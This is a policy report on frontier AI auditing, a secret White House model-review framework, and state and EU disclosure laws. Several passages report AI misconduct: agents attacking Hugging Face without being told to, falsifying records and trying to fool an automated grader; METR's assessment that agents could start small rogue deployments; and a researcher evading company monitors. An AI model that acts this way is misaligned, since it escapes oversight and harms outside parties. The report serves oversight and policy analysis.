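In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. At any level, an audit's conclusion should lapse when the company changes something the conclusion depended on, such as a safety filter. Companies change their systems so often that an annual certificate could be out of date within weeks.

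### Who pays, and what the public sees

The lead auditor should own no shares in the company, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they own. Auditing firms should not depend too heavily on one client. Other industries often cap one client's share of a firm's annual fees at 10% or 15%, but Brundage and colleagues admit that the cap for AI might have to be higher because there are so few frontier companies to audit. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

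An auditor's payment should never depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still go easy on a client that could hire it again. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. Brundage and colleagues therefore want payment models in which the audited company does not pay its auditor directly, and they called for progress towards these by the end of 2026. They would require independent payment only at AAL-3 and above.

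Under the 2026 proposal's publication rules, the company's board, its relevant executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. The report should list anything the auditor left out and explain why, including any refusal of access. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it.

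Disputes over redactions would go to arbitration, which would have helped METR with its November assessment of Anthropic. But the proposal would require less openness than Cotra asks for, since the public might receive a reliable conclusion with very little of the evidence for it.

### What each kind of access can answer

An auditor with query access, often called black-box access, sends a model prompts and reads its answers. This can show what the model is able to do and how it responds to particular requests. With the safety filters off, it can also show what would happen if they failed. Finding no dangerous behaviour is weaker evidence than finding some, because a better prompt might have drawn it out or the model might have recognised the test.

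An auditor may have partial access to a model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or full access, including its weights and the values it computes while producing an answer. Either can help the auditor judge whether the model is lying or deliberately underperforming. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

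Company records such as release approvals, incident reports, board minutes and computing accounts can show who made a decision, whether staff followed the rules and whether the company has other models. Querying a model would not show, for example, who at OpenAI let the test continue after the June 27 alert. Interviews can reveal where practice differs from the documents.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much model access helps an auditor and whether other resources can substitute for it. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. For each task, they varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it got, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power and ranged from 500 to at most 200,000 parameters.

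| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a developer reporting the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access to internals, especially the early layers |
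| Detect lies in a model's replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | The first internal layer opened to the probe |

In lie detection, access to additional layers helped little, while more queries and larger probes helped modestly. On kinds of lies the probes had not been trained on, more access did not always improve the results, but larger probes still did.

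Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies have room to negotiate. A company unwilling to open its model's internals could offer more queries and computing power instead. That trade would be reasonable for a fairness audit but a poor one for an auditor who suspected the developer of falsifying answers, since access to the internals was decisive in that task.

The experiments do not show how much access a frontier audit needs. Two of the three used very small models, and the probes were trained on examples with known answers, which real auditors often lack. The results also show only the least an auditor could achieve with given resources, because a better method might achieve more. None of the three tasks involved company records, although Goyal and colleagues say the same approach could cover documents and logs.

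### METR's four-company pilot

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the closest thing so far to an audit across several companies. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

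Confidential access mattered to these conclusions. The companies told METR how they used agents internally, described their monitoring and privately reported some incidents. They also provided information about their models' architecture, which showed that the most capable models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. An outsider could not have established this by querying the models. Because of this limit, METR thought monitoring the written reasoning was likely to work.

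The argument also relied on the companies' assurance to METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If that was untrue, the reasoning would be less reliable evidence of what the models were doing. An AAL-2 auditor would look for training records that supported the statement.

METR tested the existing monitors directly by having a researcher working inside Anthropic play a misbehaving model. The researcher got past them with modest effort. METR still judged that current models would find this very hard, because monitoring of their reasoning would almost immediately reveal that they were planning it. METR found that the quality of monitoring varied across the companies, but its summary of the report did not identify the weaker systems.

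The companies had considerable control over publication. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used. A company could also leave the pilot silently. METR noted only the omissions it considered important.

The option to leave probably made it easier to recruit companies for a first attempt. But it also makes the results harder to interpret, because a company that disliked its private report could withdraw without readers knowing. The four companies named might then be the ones with the least to hide. A better rule would let a company leave freely before METR begins testing and require METR to disclose any later withdrawal.

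The pilot falls between the first two levels of the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It covered internal models and company practices, as an AAL-2 audit would, but relied on some important statements that METR could not fully verify. It also assessed risk without checking the companies against a stated standard. METR's funding meets a stricter test than AAL-2 requires, since METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies or from people who work at frontier ones, though it does accept large amounts of free model use.

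METR thought its wide access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects needed. It wants to repeat the exercise periodically.

### What formal clearance would add

Most evaluators get access under a confidentiality contract. Formal clearance would add four things:

- **Vetting.** METR already runs background and reference checks on its own recruits. A government could look further into their finances and foreign ties, and the company would not have to rely on the auditor's judgement of its own staff.
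- **Legal penalties.** Someone who breaks a contract usually faces a claim for damages, while leaking classified information can mean prison. The difference is smaller for trade secrets, whose theft is already a crime in the United States.
- **Secure rooms.** Auditors can work on company premises with monitored computers under an ordinary contract. With clearance, an outside authority could set the rules for the room and inspect it.
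- **A duty to report.** A contract may stop an auditor from revealing a serious danger. A law could require the auditor to tell a regulator, whatever the company had agreed.

The duty to report would improve oversight the most. The other three mainly reassure the company, and on their own could make an auditor more cautious about speaking. A security clearance does not normally oblige its holder to report a company's misconduct, so lawmakers would have to create that duty separately. Auditors of listed American companies already have a limited version of it. If a board fails to deal with a serious illegal act, the auditor must ensure that the Securities and Exchange Commission is told.

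Only governments can clear someone to see classified information, such as the nuclear agency's list of warning signs for Anthropic's classifier. For access to company secrets, a licensing body could vet auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines American accounting firms. The new body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Even with a clearance or licence, auditors would have a right to enter a company only if a contract or a law gave them one.

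If one government did all the vetting, its officials could exclude an auditor who had criticised them or a company they favoured. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the licensing body's board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. This body could license auditors for most work, and only the few who need classified material would require government clearance.

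### Objections to relying on auditors

Auditors mostly work by invitation. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older METR post, listed companies' willingness to grant access as one factor in whether METR would do audits at all. An auditor who expects to need access again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standardising contracts and having governments require audits before buying AI for health or defence. These measures would help, but a company with few government customers could ignore the purchasing rule. Only a legal requirement would bind a company willing to refuse audits and accept the bad publicity.

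The shortage of experts is harder to fix quickly. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies, and US security clearances generally require citizenship, which would exclude many others. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and combining specialists from several organisations under one lead auditor. The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that researchers with only query access could handle questions such as fairness, leaving the few vetted experts to work on deception and company records.

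A shortage of auditors also encourages hiring people straight from the companies. These people know where to look, but they may be judging former colleagues or hoping to return. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor without such ties. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could be in charge in name only while a subcontractor does the work, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. A public register of auditors' previous jobs and shareholdings would let readers judge less obvious conflicts of interest.

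Every auditor is another possible source of leaks. METR allows access to most of its systems only from approved devices, keeps a log of slips and near-misses, and has its security tested at least once a year. It published these measures in February 2026, a month before the first of its two security incidents. The risk would be lower if auditors examined the most sensitive material on company premises and no one person saw all of it. But a team divided this way might miss a problem that is apparent only when someone puts the evidence together.

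### The pledge in the White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed President Trump's accord on what his administration calls "super intelligence" in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord's voluntary standards included independent audits, and that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. Basu (2026) was more critical in Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

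The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out those the companies agreed on with the administration's AI task force in December. By December 31, 2026, each company should have an external auditor, an internal team to monitor model safety and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

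The pledges remain voluntary, and the audits themselves have no deadline. Stan lists the commitment only as hiring an external auditor, so a company could meet it with a brief AAL-1 check of one product. Six companies hiring at once will also strain a small field. Brundage and colleagues warned that demanding more audits than auditors can do properly encourages them to cut corners.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the internal standards that the auditor would presumably check. The auditor could spend January helping to write those standards, but it would then be auditing its own advice. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep consulting and auditing strictly separate.

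## The White House's undisclosed framework for testing AI models

The White House persuaded six AI companies to promise to hire outside auditors, but it won't publish the framework its own agencies use to examine the companies' models. The framework lets officials inspect a powerful model before its release and help decide who gets to use it first. Participating companies know the rules, but researchers, smaller developers and allied governments have had to rely mostly on leaks.

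### From the June order to the October refusal

President Trump ordered the framework on June 2, 2026. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

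In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. Under this framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose these partners together. A rejected draft from May would have given the government 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

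On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework was complete but would not reveal what it contained or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. The next day, the White House went through the framework with staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

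Some of the contents leaked that day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the model must stay in a high-security environment where employees' access is limited and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

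On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see government records. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also covered GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate fixes for software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on September 1, arguing in its *Complaint* (2026) that developers released new models every few weeks or months, so information about the reviews would soon be out of date.

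Groups on both the left and the right supported publishing the framework. The consumer group Public Citizen and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Semafor counted more than two dozen signatory organisations.

By mid-September the government had released 132 pages, with almost everything blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government in September. Despite this agreement, the cyber director's office refused on October 30 to release any of the 30 records it had found (The Information, *Trump Administration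 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### What the index of withheld records reveals

The government provided a Vaughn index with its refusal, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it. Protect Democracy has posted the letter and index on its website, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises them.

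| Withheld record | Length | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | July 31 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

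The government was approving trusted partners five weeks before it finished the framework. Its earliest decisions therefore can't have followed the final rules, though officials may have worked from a draft.

The index also suggests how organisations become trusted partners. The government justified withholding their names partly on the grounds that it had taken them from confidential customer lists. If partners are drawn only from those lists, an independent security researcher who is not already a customer cannot qualify.

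The only record the government cited for its legal authority was the May 24 draft order, which included discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. That draft is two months older than the framework, so it can't contain a legal analysis of the framework's final terms. Such an analysis may exist, but the government did not list one. It also listed no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

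### The legal grounds for withholding

Exemption 1 covers records that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. In its letter, the cyber director's office claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, which came three days after the date of the withheld document. Protect Democracy also points out in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the June order called for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework.

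Officials may have classified the document later. The 2009 executive order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a record, if a senior official directs it. Or the framework may contain a few classified details, such as the threshold for a covered model. But agencies have to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and the government claims that none of the 60 pages contains any such part. This claim is surprising because news outlets reported the framework's main points the day after its announcement.

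Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. A company's private report of a software flaw fits that purpose much better than rules the government wrote.

Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation, so that officials can discuss options frankly. It also protects legal advice and communications with the president. The exemption fits the May draft well, but it is a weaker ground for withholding the framework, because courts generally do not treat a policy as deliberation once an agency has adopted it. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, but the White House had already gone through the framework with outside companies.

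Judges review a refusal afresh, interpret the exemptions narrowly and expect the agency to justify itself, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. But in practice, they often defer to the government on national security. The government needs only one valid exemption for each record, so it could lose the argument about deliberation and still keep the framework secret. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and none appears to have followed by early December.

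### Secret rules, test methods and results

The Next Web argues that publishing the framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't. That would be a good reason to withhold the test methods, but most of the leaked rules concern procedure. An adversary would gain little from knowing how a developer applies for a review, who decides or whether the developer can appeal.

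Some parts of the rules could be dangerous to publish. The June order called for cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, and a detailed account of where the government keeps unreleased models would help someone steal them. A list of trusted partners would show attackers which organisations had early access to a model that is good at hacking, and some of those organisations may be easier to break into than the developer. But the government could remove those passages and names and still publish its criteria for choosing partners.

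The case for keeping the test methods secret is much stronger. A good hacking test may use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If the tasks were public, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer measure general ability. A developer who knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. Protect Democracy has not asked for the classified benchmark or thresholds.

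When testing methods are secret, a poor test can go unnoticed. A multiple-choice virology test hid o3's improvement over o1, and the problem was discovered only because SecureBio could compare two ways of scoring the test. The June order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they could ask a few vetted outsiders to look for similar faults. The agencies could also publish the number and general type of tasks, and how human experts performed, without revealing any of the tasks.

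Whether it is safe to publish a model's test results depends mostly on timing and detail, as it does for biological tests. A list of the systems a model can break into would help an attacker choose targets, but an overall score would reveal little once the model is on sale. Publishing a government score would let readers check the company's figures against a test the company did not design.

### What the American and British institutes publish

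The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published results of this kind, including two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one in September 2025 and one in May 2026. It also tests American models by agreement with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

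In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's work helped other researchers and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

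The concern about misuse does not justify stopping reports like those on DeepSeek. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's open models, so attackers can find their weaknesses without CAISI's help, while many businesses that use the models could not easily do the same. The concern is stronger for an unreleased closed model, particularly if the report describes a weakness the developer has not fixed.

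Britain's AI Security Institute has published selectively since its early days. In 2024 it said its approach was to release some results, keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and withhold proprietary or security-sensitive material. That May it published results for five models without naming them. Readers could learn what models of the time could do, but not which company's safeguards were weak. The institute also released Inspect, its testing software, so other researchers can use the same tools without seeing its most sensitive questions.

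In November 2024, the British institute and CAISI's predecessor published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. They named the model and reported how it performed on biology, hacking and software tasks, and how well its safeguards held up. The two governments therefore published results for a closed American model without disclosing everything about how they tested it. Models have become far more dangerous since then, which is a reason to remove more detail from such reports, but not to stop publishing them.

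### What outsiders cannot check

Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally. The vague definitions in the leaked version leave officials a lot of discretion, so two developers with similar models could face different demands. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any decision. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies that did not get a briefing might not take part in the review because they know too little about it.

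The legal position is also unclear, and Protect Democracy argued in its complaint that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify." A purely voluntary scheme may need little legal authority, and the June order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. But the 28 withheld messages identify partners whom the government had cleared for early access, which suggests it could also refuse to clear them. Outsiders do not know whether a developer could ignore a refusal, or what law the government would rely on if a developer did so.

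There is no public evidence that the government tests for misalignment. The benchmark in the June order measures cyber capabilities, meaning what a model can do if someone asks it to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had those capabilities, but it was more worrying that they would use them against a company nobody had told them to attack. A model that would do this could get the same score as one that wouldn't. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* observes that the leaked details do not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. The full framework might include a test for misalignment, but independent evaluators do not know whether they need to test for it themselves.

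Even a good misalignment test would come too late to prevent harm from a model's internal use. At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A model that a company never planned to release, such as Anthropic's Model 2, would apparently not be reviewed.

Political pressure is the hardest problem to detect from outside. A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes, using export controls that it had never before applied to an AI model. It lifted the controls on June 30. Fear of similar action may lead companies to agree to requests that the government has no legal power to enforce. In *Uncovering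 the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) presents Protect Democracy's argument that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that refused to allow certain uses of their technology.

Favouritism would be equally hard to detect. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, the leaked framework exempts open models, although officials told companies they were considering including them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff attended the August meetings, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met President Trump the week before. This does not show that Nvidia influenced the exemption. There may be sound reasons for it, but the administration has not published any. It also has not said how many organisations applied for early access or how many it turned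 down, although these figures would reveal nothing about the tests or any customer.

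## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

The White House's reviews are voluntary and follow secret rules, but California, New York and the European Union have passed public laws on what frontier AI companies must disclose and to whom. Under all three, companies give the public summaries and give a regulator more information in confidence. The laws differ widely in how much more the regulator gets and how soon.

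### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to escape its developer's or user's control, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or help someone make a weapon. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally.

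When a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this information in a system card. The law does not require sample questions or comparisons with human experts, so a company could comply with a report that would score poorly under STREAM.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It does not have to say whether its conclusions depended on the removed material, although METR does so in its redaction statements. The developer also need not weigh its trade secrets against the public's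 interest in the information, a step Belfield thinks the Seoul commitments require.

Nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction, and the company does not have to file the original with the state. But it must keep the original for five years, which preserves evidence for California's attorney general, the only person who can sue for penalties under the law.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A court might not treat a claim about research speed, such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", as a statement about catastrophic risk. Even if it did, the exception would probably protect a claim worded that carefully.

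The state learns more than the public does about models that companies use only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law therefore covers a model such as Anthropic's Model 2 even if no customer ever uses it. But officials receive only the summary, and the law does not explicitly entitle them to demand the full assessment.

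The public cannot obtain these summaries, or companies' incident reports, through a public records request. Lawmakers justified the exemption by saying that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed software flaw, but the exemption covers the whole report, including the date of the incident, and has no time limit.

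### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawmakers had replaced much of the original text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also dropped the original bill's independent audit requirement.

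Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The wording differs slightly, because New York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject. Both laws allow redactions on the same grounds and require companies to explain them and keep the original.

New York gives its regulator more power. The New York State Senate's bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. A company needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office can also write regulations requiring companies to report or publish more, including information about an incident after it happens. It could use this power to fill some of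 the gaps left by California's law without new legislation.

New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law. It apparently meant to exempt the internal-use summaries too, but the January bill text cites section 1421 for them, and the duty to submit them is in section 1422. California's exemption cites the correct section, so New York's drafters may have introduced the error when they adapted it. Unless the signed version fixed the error, a journalist could argue that the summaries can be requested under the public records law. The company could still object that they contain trade secrets.

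### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

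Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a report that describes the model, its test results and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the risk acceptable. The company normally gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time of release. It can't redact this copy unless a national security law requires it to. European officials should therefore see the company's full argument rather than the summary that California's officials see.

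Signatories must publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who applies the law, to keep what they learn confidential. It specifically protects trade secrets, source code, security interests and the effectiveness of investigations. Officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it. The article does not list embarrassment as a reason for confidentiality, but a company may claim that a document containing an embarrassing fact also contains a trade secret, and the Commission can stay silent about both while it investigates.

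The Code also requires companies to protect their models against at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, and OpenAI and Anthropic may not yet fully meet it.

The Code goes well beyond either state law on outside evaluation. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched for evaluators and found none. After release, they must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model's chain of thought and to a version with few safeguards. This access would supply some of the evidence researchers lose when a company hides its models' reasoning from customers.

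| Audience | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Framework; summaries of risk assessments at release; explained redactions; anonymised yearly report on incidents | Almost the same, with the first yearly report due in 2028 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Regulator | Summaries on internal use, usually quarterly; incident reports within 15 days | Summaries on internal use, usually quarterly; incident reports within 72 hours; details of the company's owners | Full model reports at release; incident reports within 2 to 15 days; further information on request |
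| Outside evaluator | No right of access | No right of access | Access under the Code, with exceptions; the Commission can also appoint experts to evaluate a model |

### Applying the laws to the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the three laws because an unreleased OpenAI model was behind most of it. New York's law was not yet in force, but it uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident". The definition covers four kinds of event:

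- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

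No deaths or injuries came to light, and nothing suggests that the damage approached $1 billion, so only the last category could plausibly apply. The agents had falsified some of their records and aimed to fool an automated grader, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not trying to make them deceive anyone. OpenAI could reply that a grader is neither a control nor a monitor, or that the falsified records Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments. It could therefore argue in good faith that it had nothing to report about its agents' attack on another company.

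The first category has a similar weakness. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, neither state law would treat the theft as a critical safety incident, even though the harm may come much later. The EU's Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack on July 20. If the attack qualified, the company would have had until about July 23 to report it to New York, until July 25 to report it under the Code, and until August 4 to report it to California. OpenAI told the public on July 21, before any of these deadlines, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in five days earlier. The deadlines matter more when an incident has no outside victim who can disclose it.

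An early report is also of limited use if it contains very little. California asks for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The company may amend its report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. These terms were still in the version of California's code that CounselStack reproduces. A report limited to what California asks for would not answer most of the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues investigated, including what instructions the agents had received and how they had reasoned. The EU's Code asks for the chain of events and an analysis of the causes, with updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident.

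None of the three laws would have made OpenAI's report public or given METR the right to investigate. From January 1, 2027, California will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year. The law covers so few companies that any recognisable account of the Hugging Face attack would identify OpenAI, so officials may have to remove most of the informative details. They could avoid this, without harming anyone, by naming the company whenever it had already disclosed the incident itself.

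### The Commission's inquiries

The first major use of the EU's rules concerns this attack and the three incidents at Anthropic. On October 14, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The AI Office had gained its enforcement powers only on August 2.

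Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and the public has not seen the exact questions or the replies.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had also wanted to know whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds that the company broke the rules.

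The companies have a serious legal defence because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that arise from development. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

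The exemption is a strong defence for OpenAI's internal model, which was not on the market. It is weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe. If the companies win on this point, the Commission may have little power over accidents in the tests they run before release. The full model report would not help much either, because it is due only when a model goes on sale.

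So far, the inquiry shows that a regulator with legal powers can insist on more than the documents a company chooses to provide. The inquiry has also been slow. METR and Redwood had finished their visits to OpenAI by mid-August, but nearly five months after the attack the Commission had still not decided whether to open formal proceedings.

### Staff, security and penalties

None of the three laws requires the regulator to employ a minimum number of experts or meet a specific security standard. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It may be good at coordinating the response to an AI incident, but judging whether a company has understated a model's risk requires different skills. New York's Department of Financial Services has experience with banks' cybersecurity, though it will also need people who understand frontier models.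 The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but its work included promoting AI as well as regulating it.

New York has the best way of funding oversight. Large developers must each pay a proportional share of the costs of running its new office, and a developer can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding. Salaries may still be a problem, since any regulator will compete with frontier companies for the same experts.

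The need for security depends on what a regulator holds. California's officials must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to reports on internal use, while New York's must take "all reasonable precautions". Neither office has to hold model weights, and a short summary might contain little of use to a thief. The EU's AI Office is a more attractive target because it receives full reports from several competing companies. It could reduce the risk of theft by reading the most sensitive passages on a company's premises and keeping only its own notes.

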